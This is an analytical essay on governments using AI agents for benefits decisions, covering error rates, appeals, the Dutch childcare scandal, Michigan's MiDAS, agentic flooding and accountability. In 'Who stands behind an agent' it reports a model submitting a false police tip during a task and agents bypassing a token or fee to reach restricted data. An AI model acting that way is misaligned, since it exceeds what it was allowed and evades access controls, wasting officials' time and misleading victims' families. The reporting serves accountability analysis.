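Suppose the agent counts holiday bonuses as regular income, and 3 per cent of the million files contain one. It would get 30,000 files wrong. If 200 caseworkers split the files equally and one of them made the same mistake, that caseworker would get only 150 wrong. Officials can also share an error if they all follow the same faulty manual. But when only some of them misread a rule, their decisions differ from their colleagues', and someone can notice. An agent's systematic errors produce no such inconsistency, because it applies the same misreading to every file.

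If 2 per cent of the million decisions are wrong, they affect 20,000 people. If one in ten of those people appeals and wins, the office corrects 2,000 errors and 18,000 remain. This estimate is optimistic, because half of the errors in the earlier oversight example were in grants. Few people appeal against a grant, either because it is too generous or because they haven't noticed it is too small.

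Far fewer errors remain if the office responds to each successful appeal by searching for other people affected by the same fault. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 errors come from 30 recurring faults that affect 500 people each. At the same appeal rate, each fault leads to about 50 successful appeals. If the office traces each fault and finds everyone affected, it corrects all 15,000 errors. It also corrects 500 of the 5,000 isolated errors through appeals, which leaves 4,500 errors uncorrected instead of 18,000.

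This works only if somebody appeals. Suppose a fault affects 500 people who speak little of the country's language, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appealing successfully. There is then a 61 per cent chance that none of them does, in which case the office never learns of the fault. The office therefore still needs to check random samples of its decisions.

The success rate of appeals is a poor measure of how many people should have appealed. In Britain, claimants have recently won about two thirds of tribunal hearings on the main disability benefit, but fewer than one in ten initial decisions led to an appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so the success rate doesn't apply to everyone who accepted a refusal. Michigan avoided this problem by reviewing its files, and found that 93 per cent of 22,427 fraud findings by its MIDAS system were wrong.

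The Netherlands has unusually detailed figures on people who gave up. Its scheme for compensating parents whom the state treated unjustly over childcare benefits first gave each applicant a quick check and then a full assessment. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* ("Progress report on the benefits redress operation"; Palmen, 2026) reports that about 14,740 parents failed the quick check but were found to be victims in the full assessment. Another 5,286 people withdrew after failing the quick check. The report's totals imply that roughly four in ten of those who carried on were successful. If the people who withdrew had succeeded at the same rate, about 2,000 of them would have been recognised as victims. The true number is probably lower, since people with weak claims had more reason to withdraw, but it is unlikely to be zero.

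### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of parents' childcare costs. The tax office pays it in advance based on estimates and calculates the final amount after the year ends, so an ordinary family can owe money back. In 2013, news that Bulgarian gangs had collected Dutch allowances with false registrations led politicians to demand tougher action against fraud.

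From that year until 2019, the tax office used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and scored each new one, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, found that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. Officials also used nationality outside the model. After one suspicion of fraud, for example, they requested a list of applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

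Separate fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and treated all their customers as suspects. In 2014 the tax office stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing what each parent had done wrong. The parents then had to produce contracts, invoices and bank statements, sometimes for several years.

Under the recovery rules, small gaps in this evidence led to large debts. In an invented example, a family has childcare costs of 10,000 euros, receives an allowance of 8,000 and has to pay the other 2,000 itself, but can prove that it paid only 1,500. A proportional rule would grant 80 per cent of the proven 9,500 euros, or 7,600, and the family would repay 400. The tax office instead read the law as all or nothing, and would have demanded the full 8,000. It also wrongly accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, and refused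 them a payment plan they could afford.

Appeals failed because the highest court for these cases, the administrative division of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing reading, so a parent could prove that the demand was ruinous and still lose. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. The Council of State changed its reading only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021.

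### What the algorithm caused

People often blame the scandal on a discriminatory algorithm. To check this, the next table shows what would probably have happened without each of the scandal's main causes.

| Cause | What it contributed | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model | More checks on people without Dutch nationality | Fraud teams would still have stopped payments at whole agencies, and a missing receipt would still have cost a full year's allowance |
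| Officials' conduct | Suspicion of whole groups, wrongful accusations of intent, refusal of payment plans | The model would still have selected people unfairly, and many would still have faced debts for the full allowance |
| The all-or-nothing reading of the law | Debts of thousands of euros for small shortfalls | Selection would still have discriminated, but a typical shortfall would have cost hundreds of euros |

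The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the law and the officials largely determined what then happened to them. It is much less clear how many victims the model selected, because many came to officials' attention through the fraud teams. A perfectly fair model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the debts would have been just as large.

This doesn't excuse the use of nationality. Palmen reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 individual complaints against the benefits office and found race discrimination in 28 of them, indirect in 27 cases and direct in one. Only people who chose to complain are counted, so the share among all victims could be quite different. The rulings also concern the office's overall treatment of parents and do not isolate the effect of the model.

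The scandal shows why the invented housing office can't rely on appeals alone. Even if every appeal had reached an independent judge on time, parents would still have lost as long as the judges accepted the wrong rule. When many people lose for the same reason and the results look absurd, someone has to report the rule to the legislature as possibly faulty. The office could require this whenever its reviewers uphold, say, 50 demands that they consider unreasonable.

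### Compensation so far

Sandra Palmen is now the state secretary for redress. By 31 December 2025, the scheme had received 69,577 applications and recognised 43,753 parents as victims. It had awarded them an average of 40,418 euros each in the quick check and full assessment. Recognised victims get at least 30,000 euros. The formula includes an extra 25 per cent of the money they lost out on and 500 euros for each half-year that the problems lasted. Parents can claim separately for damage beyond these amounts.

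The awards add up to about 1.8 billion euros, or 16 per cent of the 11.3 billion budgeted for 2020 to 2028. The rest covers such things as additional damage, debts, payments to children and former partners, and the staff who run the scheme. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put the budget at close to 12 billion.

The redress scheme has its own backlog of appeals. By the end of 2025 it had received 19,903 objections and dealt with 11,200. Between August and December it completed 1,839 while 1,788 new ones arrived, so the backlog shrank by only 51. Of the objections that ended in a formal decision, 37 per cent succeeded at least in part. An independent committee that reviewed planned rejections disagreed with the office in only about 3 per cent of cases in 2025. The two groups of cases differ, and parents who object may bring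 new facts, but the committee's figure alone would have made the office's decisions look much sounder than the objections suggest.

A second committee advises on objections, but the office does not have to follow its advice. The committee advises only once per file, even if new facts emerge later. In late 2025, it took an average of 21 weeks to give its advice once a file was complete, down from 28 in 2024.

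Claims for additional damage are also slow. A foundation that handles them was completing about 300 a month in September, but needed to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). Parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation took up their claims, according to parliamentary questions by Moinat (*De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). In October, the state secretary repeated in a letter that the 2027 target was under pressure (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026). Compensation claims are also continuing in court. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti told parliament that a recent ruling held the state liable for harm to a victim's children (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den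 Haag*, 2026).

Victims had to apply to the main scheme by the end of 2023. Under a smaller scheme for the housing, healthcare and child allowances, the office uses its own files to find people and contacts them without an application. About 4,800 people whom the office had wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence have received payments this way. The office is also paying interest on late compensation and has prepared to automate part of that work. This is a good use of automation, because the office can calculate the payments from dates and amounts it already holds, and victims don't have to prove their suffering again.

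Deadlines need some flexibility too. Another 286 parents applied for additional damages in April and May 2026, after the deadline, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. The office weighs each late applicant's interests before it rejects the claim.

### When citizens use AI to apply and appeal

Until recently, the effort of writing an appeal deterred many people. Now someone can photograph a refusal letter, ask a chatbot whether the refusal is correct and have an objection ready in minutes. This is good news for the 18,000 people in the example whose errors remain, but the office may receive far more appeals than it has staff to read.

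Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define agentic flooding as a surge in demand that is caused by AI use and substantially strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. Flooding can involve more requests, or longer and more complicated ones. For instance, some German social courts attribute a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some of the submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

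The study, published in August 2026, scanned 13 areas of government in 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them. A language model listed 2,288 services that might be under pressure. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other credible source who attributed the change to AI. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both had happened. In 87 per cent of cases, the mechanism was that AI made text easier to produce, usually with a person still doing the rest of the work. Agents that navigate government websites by themselves were not yet a visible cause.

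Schmitz and colleagues say these data can't show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The researchers argue that an alternative explanation would require many separate officials to have made the same mistake. But officials read the same news, so they could share a mistake, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own refusals. A cut in benefits could also cause a wave of court cases that people happen to write with AI. The study probably missed many cases, though, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not its help with a short form.

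The study also proposes a matrix of 13 factors for judging how exposed a service is to flooding, with five covering its likelihood and eight its severity. The table applies the main factors to the invented office.

| Factor | New applications | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools that can do the work are widely available | Yes | Yes |
| The channel is easy for software to use | Partly, since applicants log in and fill in a form | Yes, since anyone can send a letter of any length |
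| Effort has kept people away until now | Moderately | Strongly, because appeals seem to require legal knowledge |
| Success is valuable | Yes, about 300 euros a month | Yes, the same amount |
| The service has little spare capacity | No, because the agent handles clear cases | Yes, because officials must read each file |
| The law requires a response | Yes | Yes |
| The budget assumes that many people won't claim | Yes | Partly |

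Appeals are clearly more exposed to flooding than applications are. If 5 per cent of the 200,000 people with adverse decisions appeal and each appeal takes two hours, the office needs about 13 reviewers. If AI raises the share to 25 per cent, it needs 63. Applications are a greater threat to the budget, because the government has to pay an eligible family that finally claims its allowance. It is a little unfair to call such claims flooding, since parliament promised these families the money.

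The matrix draws on theory and earlier surges as well as the new cases. Nobody has yet tested whether its factors predict flooding, so the office should use it to decide what to examine first rather than as a forecast.

### Fees and equal access

Governments can respond by discouraging requests or by handling more of them. They had already added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases and introduced AI tools in 21. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation. Governments can impose such obstacles quickly, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to work, as they did in earlier surges. But obstacles deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills the most.

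From 2013, workers in Britain had to pay up to 1,200 pounds to take an employer to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. The success rate also fell, whereas it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred hopeless claims. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice. Refunding the fee to people who win is of limited help, because a family that has just lost its housing allowance may not have 50 euros to pay in advance. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

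A fee would not shorten a 4,000-page submission either. The housing office could instead use a form with fields for the wrong fact, the correct one and the supporting evidence, plus space for anything else. An AI tool could then group appeals that raise the same point. If 3,000 people object to the treatment of holiday bonuses, that suggests a fault in the rule, which a reviewer can settle once so that the office can recalculate all 3,000 claims.

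The office can also prevent some appeals by explaining its decisions better. In the Dutch redress scheme, the share of parents who objected to their full assessments fell from 24 per cent in the year to mid-2024 to 17 per cent in the following year, after the office had introduced measures to prevent objections, though other changes may also have contributed. A falling rate is good news only if audits confirm that decisions have improved, because people also stop objecting when they lose hope.

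Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to audit their exposure now, clarify which responses are legal, and add digital identity checks to the most exposed services. Identity checks would let the office limit each person to one open appeal per decision without charging a fee. That limit would not prevent long submissions, and the office must keep a paper or telephone route for people without a digital identity.

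### Who stands behind an agent

Some agents use government websites without acting for any citizen. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of a task it was working on. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

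Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing a token or fee to reach restricted data. Some cases involved federal, state or local government sites in the United States. The company considers the real-world impact minimal, and one tip that an agent submitted landed in a spam folder, which supports that view. But the spam filter may have caught it by luck, and a more convincing tip could have taken up days of detectives' time and given a grieving family false hope. The cases of agents bypassing a token or fee also suggest that a payment page is a weak defence against a persistent agent.

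The housing office needs to know whether a real person has authorised the agent to take this particular step. A test to prove that the user is human is not much help, because software can now pass many of these tests and a disabled applicant may legitimately want an agent to do the typing.

It could do this with a digital mandate. The cleaner would log in with her own identity and authorise an agent, until a set date, to read her file and lodge an appeal. The agent would use its own credentials, never her password, so the office's log would separate its actions from hers. She could cancel the mandate at any time. If the agent tried to withdraw the appeal or change the bank account for her payments, the office would first ask her to confirm through a channel the agent can't use, such as a letter or a call to a number already on file.

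A mandate shows who is behind a message but not whether the message is true. An agent might invent a shift or attach the wrong payslip. The office should show the applicant the key facts in plain language and ask for confirmation before it relies on them. If a confirmed fact turns out to be wrong, the office should let the applicant correct it before anyone alleges fraud. The Dutch tax office did great harm by treating mistakes as deliberate, and applicants who rely on software will make mistakes that they don't understand.

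Identity checks don't suit every form. A witness to a murder may be willing to speak only anonymously, so a login that would have stopped Claude's tip might also stop a true one. The police have to treat anonymous tips as unproven leads and look for other evidence, as they did before AI. Agencies could also offer developers copies of their forms for testing agents, which don't send submissions to anyone. These copies would not have prevented the Philadelphia tip, because the model was working on pages chosen at random. Anthropic would have had to block it from submitting forms on live sites.

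## Deciding who answers when the agent is wrong

An appeal can reverse a wrong decision, but someone still has to answer for the harm the decision did in the meantime. Suppose a tenant's employer corrects an income figure in the tax register, and the housing office's agent leaves the correction out of its summary of the file. An official relies on the summary and refuses the allowance. The tenant wins on appeal three months later, but by then the landlord has evicted the family.

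### Who can question whom

Five actors had a part in this refusal. The table shows what each should have to explain and who could demand the explanation, although the details vary between countries.

| Actor | What it should explain | Who can demand an answer | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Why the office may use an agent where incomes often change | Parliament | The post, or the programme's budget |
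| Deploying agency | Why nobody tested whether summaries include corrections | Courts, parliament, auditors, the ombudsman, the data protection authority | The case, damages, permission to use the data |
| Supervising official | Whether they opened the register, and had time to | The agency as employer, or a court that calls them as a witness | The job, but seldom their own money |
| Vendor | Whether it knew that its product dropped corrections | The agency under the contract, and the data protection authority for data it handles | Fees, the contract |
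| Model developer | Whether an update changed how the model summarises | Mainly the vendor | The vendor's business |

The tenant would probably need more than one forum, because their powers differ.

| Forum | What it can do about the refusal | What it usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Question the minister, hold an inquiry, change the law | Decide the tenant's claim |
| Court | Annul the refusal and, where the law allows, award damages | Look for other victims |
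| Audit office | Inspect thousands of files and publish the error rate | Order compensation |
| Ombudsman | Investigate free of charge, recommend an apology and payment | Force the office to comply |
| Data protection authority | Order the office to correct the data or stop using it | Rule on housing law |
| Press | Publish documents and find other families | Make anyone answer |

A court can help this tenant, and an audit office can find other people whose corrections went missing. The press lacks formal powers, but its reports often prompt the other forums to act. Fines work less well against public bodies than against companies. A fine on the housing office would only move taxpayers' money from one public account to another, and the GDPR lets each EU country decide whether its data protection authority can fine public bodies.

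The vendor and the developer are the hardest to reach. The developer may have no contract with the housing office, in which case the office has to send its questions through the vendor.

### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People normally deserve blame for a result only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. A programmer who writes every rule meets these conditions. But nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do. The system can't take the blame for its actions, and Matthias concluded that its maker and operator can't fairly take the blame for some of them either.

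The office could have predicted that the agent would drop some corrections, even though nobody could have predicted that it would drop the one in the tenant's file. If tests show that the agent omits something important from one summary in 200, and officials rely on 200,000 summaries a year, the office should expect about 1,000 omissions a year. It chose to launch the agent without a check for such omissions. According to *Governing with agentic AI*, a person still sets an agentic system's goal and boundaries, and a forum can ask that person to justify both. Matthias's argument is stronger for an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. Even then, the law can make the state pay without blaming anyone.

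In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. In the tenant's case, the tax register might store corrections in a separate field, the vendor's software might read only the main one, the agency might have accepted the software without testing it, and the official trusted the summary. Each party could truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without the others. Thompson wanted to judge individuals by what they had contributed and could have known. He thought it wrong to place all the responsibility on the person at the top or to spread it over the whole organisation.

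A decision record makes that kind of judgement possible, but judging takes time, and the tenant should not have to wait. The agency can compensate the family for the whole loss first and then argue with the vendor and the tax authority about their shares of the cost.

Blame sometimes falls on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The operator shields the technology and its makers from blame, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

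An official who approves an agent's refusals is not always to blame when one is wrong, especially since people often fail to correct an agent's bad advice. If the official had half an hour for the file, access to the register and the authority to disagree, they are at fault for not checking. If the office allowed 60 seconds a file, the manager who set that target should answer for the error.

Blame can also end up with the machine if an agency announces only that "the system made an error". Schmitz and Bryson call this an ethics sink.

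### The state answers for its tools

Courts have mostly held that public bodies remain responsible when they use software. In 2020, the Court of Appeal in England ruled against South Wales Police over its use of a facial-recognition product whose maker kept details of the training data secret. The court understood the maker's commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the police still had a duty to satisfy themselves that the software was not biased by race or sex.

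The same court ruled against the British welfare ministry that year. Some working mothers were paid early when payday fell on a weekend. The benefit software then counted two salaries in one month and none in the next, so the mothers lost money over the year. The ministry argued that changing an automated system would be costly and complicated, but the court found it irrational to leave the problem unsolved.

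In August 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Tennessee had unlawfully cut people off from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some of them lost coverage because of faults in an eligibility system that the consultancy Deloitte had built. The state had to answer for those faults in court, but Deloitte was not a defendant.

These rulings do more to prevent future harm than to compensate for past losses. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal led to large payments, but only after years of political pressure. In Michigan, it took a long time to establish even a right to sue for money.

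### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system for handling claims, in October 2013. The system checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it averaged a person's earnings over a quarter, which produced the same kind of false result as in Robodebt. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that claimants had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. The claimant then owed the disputed benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a dispute over 1,500 dollars could become a debt of 7,500 dollars before interest.

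Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency claimed he had deceived it and owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing system, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the state took his tax refund. The agency eventually read what he had submitted and accepted that he had been entitled to the money. In September 2015 it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned what it had taken.

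There were tens of thousands of similar cases. The agency's first review found the 93 per cent error rate mentioned earlier. Its fuller review, completed in 2017, covered 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some involvement of staff | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 false findings. The table shows that staff involvement didn't guarantee a sound decision. It doesn't prove that staff halved the error rate, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. The state stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings by itself in 2015, and refunded about 21 million dollars.

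Bauserman and two others sued the agency on behalf of everyone affected. They argued that it had violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process by taking their property without meaningful notice or a chance to be heard. The courts spent the first years deciding whether the three had sued in time. In 2017, an appeals court found that all of them were too late. The state Supreme Court decided in 2019 that the six-month filing period began only when the state took someone's property. Under that rule, Bauserman and Teddy Broe had filed in time, but Karl Williams had not.

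In July 2022, the court ruled by four votes to three that the claimants could seek damages. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 people could now sue. Under the ruling, people can seek damages for violations of their rights under the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. An ordinary benefits appeal was not an adequate remedy here because the claimants objected to how the agency had used MiDAS to take their property, not just to the amount of a benefit.

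The court also held that the state can be liable for what its agents do even when they are not following an official policy or custom. The court meant human agents, but the rule would make it hard for Michigan to escape liability by arguing that its software did something nobody had intended.

Justice Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature should create new claims for damages, and that judges would accept another remedy as adequate only if it matched the one they would have chosen. This objection is serious because taxpayers pay the damages. Justice Welch, who joined the majority, pointed out that legislators can limit the cost by providing an adequate remedy themselves. Michigan could therefore have avoided much of this liability with a working appeals process.

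The ruling allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide whether they were true, and no trial ever did. The state agreed in October 2022 to settle for 20 million dollars, but only people whose money it had taken could share in the settlement. People whom the system had falsely accused but who had paid nothing got no compensation for the months of worry. The companies that helped build MiDAS were not defendants in Bauserman's case, so it did not establish their share of the fault.

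### Where state liability leaves gaps

A person's rights can depend on which government used the software. In Michigan, governmental immunity is no defence to claims under the state constitution, as Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains. But the US Supreme Court has almost entirely ruled out damages claims under the federal constitution that Congress has not specifically authorised, according to Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). If a federal agency used a copy of MiDAS, the people harmed might have to sue under a statute instead, and that statute could exclude them.

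Trade secrecy can stop people from finding out what went wrong. Houston's school district used software to score its teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. The teachers could not check their scores because the vendor treated its formulas as trade secrets. In 2017, a federal judge allowed their due-process claim to go to trial because a teacher could lose their job over an unnoticed error in the data or the code, and the district then settled.

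Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials at the UK's technology ministry call their partnerships with AI vendors "collaborations", not "procurement", because they intend to develop the tools further instead of using them as sold. This matters if a memorandum of understanding replaces a contract, since such memoranda usually create no duties that a court can enforce.

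Even a proper contract may protect the vendor more than the public. Suppose the housing office pays its vendor 2 million euros a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the missing corrections led to 2,000 wrongful refusals that cost families 3,000 euros each, the damage would be 6 million euros. Taxpayers would pay at least 4 million of it, and the vendor would have less reason to prevent the next fault.

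Suing the vendor directly is rarely an option. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims won't have to prove negligence, but it applies to injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. If the eviction made the tenant ill, they might be able to claim for the illness, but not for the missing allowance.

Other harms never reach a court because there is no decision to challenge. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) gives the example of a screening system that wrongly marks an application for benefits as suspicious or incomplete, which delays help while staff review it. The office could treat any delay beyond a fixed period as a refusal, so the applicant can appeal. Small losses are another obstacle, because nobody will pay a lawyer 2,000 euros to recover 900.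 Group claims help, but Bauserman's took seven years to settle.

### Guardians for digital employees

A government can reduce these problems by deciding, before it switches the agent on, who will answer for the agent's mistakes. Since 2024, for example, Australian agencies have had to name officials accountable for their use of AI.

Futian, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, goes further and makes a person answerable for each AI system. In early 2025 it introduced 70 "digital employees" that use a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Human Resources Online's *Shenzhen Futian launches its first cohort of 70 DeepSeek-powered AI 'employees'* lists document processing, public services, emergency management and attracting investment among their tasks, and gives a reported error rate below 5 per cent. Gao Zeng, deputy head of the bureau in charge, told China Daily (2025) that AI could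 not make independent decisions and that each digital employee had a "human guardian" to ensure accountability. The department that uses the system appoints the guardian, who directs the system's work and has to answer for any problems.

This gives everyone a name to start with, which the tenant in the invented case would not have, and encourages the guardian to pay attention. But it can also create a moral crumple zone, because the guardian didn't choose the model, write the contract or decide how many files the system handles. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a system that produces 1,000 documents a month makes 50 faulty ones, and the guardian answers for all of them whether or not they have time to read them.

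The systems have since become more independent. In March 2026, the district released a second version with agents that can divide up tasks, schedule them and correct their own errors. *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026) calls them the first deployed "Government Claws". They run on the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the company Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology develops them for the district (*Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency*, China Daily, 2026). One of their jobs is to analyse citizens' requests and trace the causes of problems, which used to take staff two weeks to a month for each area of public welfare.

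The rules for supervising these systems date from 2024, before any of them existed. Under the rules, China Daily reports, designated staff oversee the system and verify its results. The district now advertises "autonomous decision-making", although a year earlier one of its officials said AI could not make independent decisions. If an agent produces a month's worth of analysis from a single command, the staff member who has to verify it will either spend much of a month checking it or trust the result.

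The named official who can stop the housing agent should therefore also be senior enough to change its workload and refuse its next update. Caseworkers would answer for how they handled individual files, and the official would answer for whether the caseworkers had a fair chance of catching mistakes.

### Contracts, audits and registration

A named official can answer questions only if the vendor has to supply the facts. The best time to secure that duty is during procurement, when the vendor wants the sale. A group of public buyers working with the European Commission has published model clauses for AI contracts, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The invented office should ask for complete logs, notice before any change of model, and the right to show technical documents to courts and to an applicant's expert. It should also exclude wrongful decisions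 from any cap on liability. A vendor will charge more for that, but the higher price would reveal a risk that the public otherwise carries unknowingly. A small town has less bargaining power than a national ministry, so towns would do better to buy together.

An agency has to enforce its own contracts, and one that chose a bad system may prefer to keep quiet. An independent auditor can find faults even if the agency doesn't complain. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, only three met all its basic requirements. Before any tenant lost a home, an auditor could have checked whether the housing agent's summaries included corrections. But auditors can inspect only a few systems a year, and most can't order an agency to stop using one. Parliament could address the second problem by requiring the minister to respond to an audit within a fixed time and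 to suspend any system with a serious unrepaired fault.

Registration helps when nobody knows which agent acted. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that would show which AI agent is involved in an interaction. If every message and database entry from a government agent carried its identifier, the tenant's lawyer could trace the missing correction to the housing agent, the tax authority's agent or neither. This would be more useful than a public register that lists systems but not their actions. However, an identifier doesn't make an agent behave well, and it is only useful if it leads to an organisation that has to answer for what the agent did.

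| Measure | What it would do for the evicted tenant | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Named senior official | Give parliament and the ombudsman someone to question | The official may lack facts that the vendor holds |
| Guardian for each agent | Provide a contact who knows the system | The guardian may take the blame for other people's choices |
| Procurement clauses | Let the office obtain the logs and recover the compensation | The tenant can't usually enforce the contract |
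| Independent audit | Find the fault before the eviction, with luck | Most auditors can't order a remedy |
| Agent registration | Show which agent dropped the correction | It does not decide who pays |

The measures depend on one another. If the office could adopt only two, it should choose the senior official and strict contract clauses, because together they put someone in charge and give that person the means to get answers.

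### Making the agent itself liable

Some people have proposed making AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons, although they have no minds. An agent with its own insured fund could pay the evicted tenant quickly, without a dispute over which of the five actors was at fault.

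More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the Parliament itself concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality. One problem is that an agent has only the money that someone gives it. If the ministry put 1 million euros in the fund and the damage came to 6 million, personality would leave families with the rest of the loss, much as the vendor's liability cap would. The comparison with companies is also weak. Courts can fine or imprison a company's directors, and its shareholders can lose their money, so these people have reasons to make it behave. An agent has no reason to fear a judgment, and the people behind it could use its separate status to avoid liability themselves.

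Air Canada tried something like this defence after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The useful part of the proposal is quick payment without proof of fault, which the government can provide by setting up a compensation fund in its own name. The legal duties that O'Keefe and colleagues propose for agents are different, because they need not replace anyone else's liability.

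### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving an AI system the title of a public office. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes a Facebook user who wrote, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

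Diella never legally took office. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree on the new cabinet did not mention it, and that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. A separate legal provision made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". The Presidency told Euronews Albania that it had assigned him this as a specific function (*How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*). The arrangement partly answers a philosopher who told Channels Television that entrusting public decisions to a machine means the end of accountability, because Parliament can question Rama and vote him out. It can't cross-examine Diella, which appeared there that September in a video of an avatar reading a script.

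A lawsuit soon tested the arrangement. Anila Bisha, an actor, had licensed her face and voice for the portal's assistant for a year and says nobody told her they would also represent a minister. She sued the Council of Ministers, the state's information agency AKSHI, a private company and Rama, and asked for 1 million euros (Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government denies her claims. She did not sue Diella, since it could not own or pay the money.

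The people who run the system also matter more than its title because they could be corrupt. Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director and deputy director in an investigation into rigged tenders. None of the accused had been indicted by August, and Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The charges may prove unfounded, but software that can't take a bribe is no protection if someone who can take one is able to change its criteria or the data it receives. Giving the software an avatar and a minister's title could make people less likely to suspect such tampering.

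Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). In practice, Diella still works mostly on the portal. A new version, released around the start of November, lets people ask for a service in ordinary language, then opens the service and helps them until they have the finished document. This makes Diella roughly the same kind of agent as Ukraine's Diia.AI. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports that by 17 November it had handled more than 3 million interactions since its launch and helped to issue over 160,000 documents.

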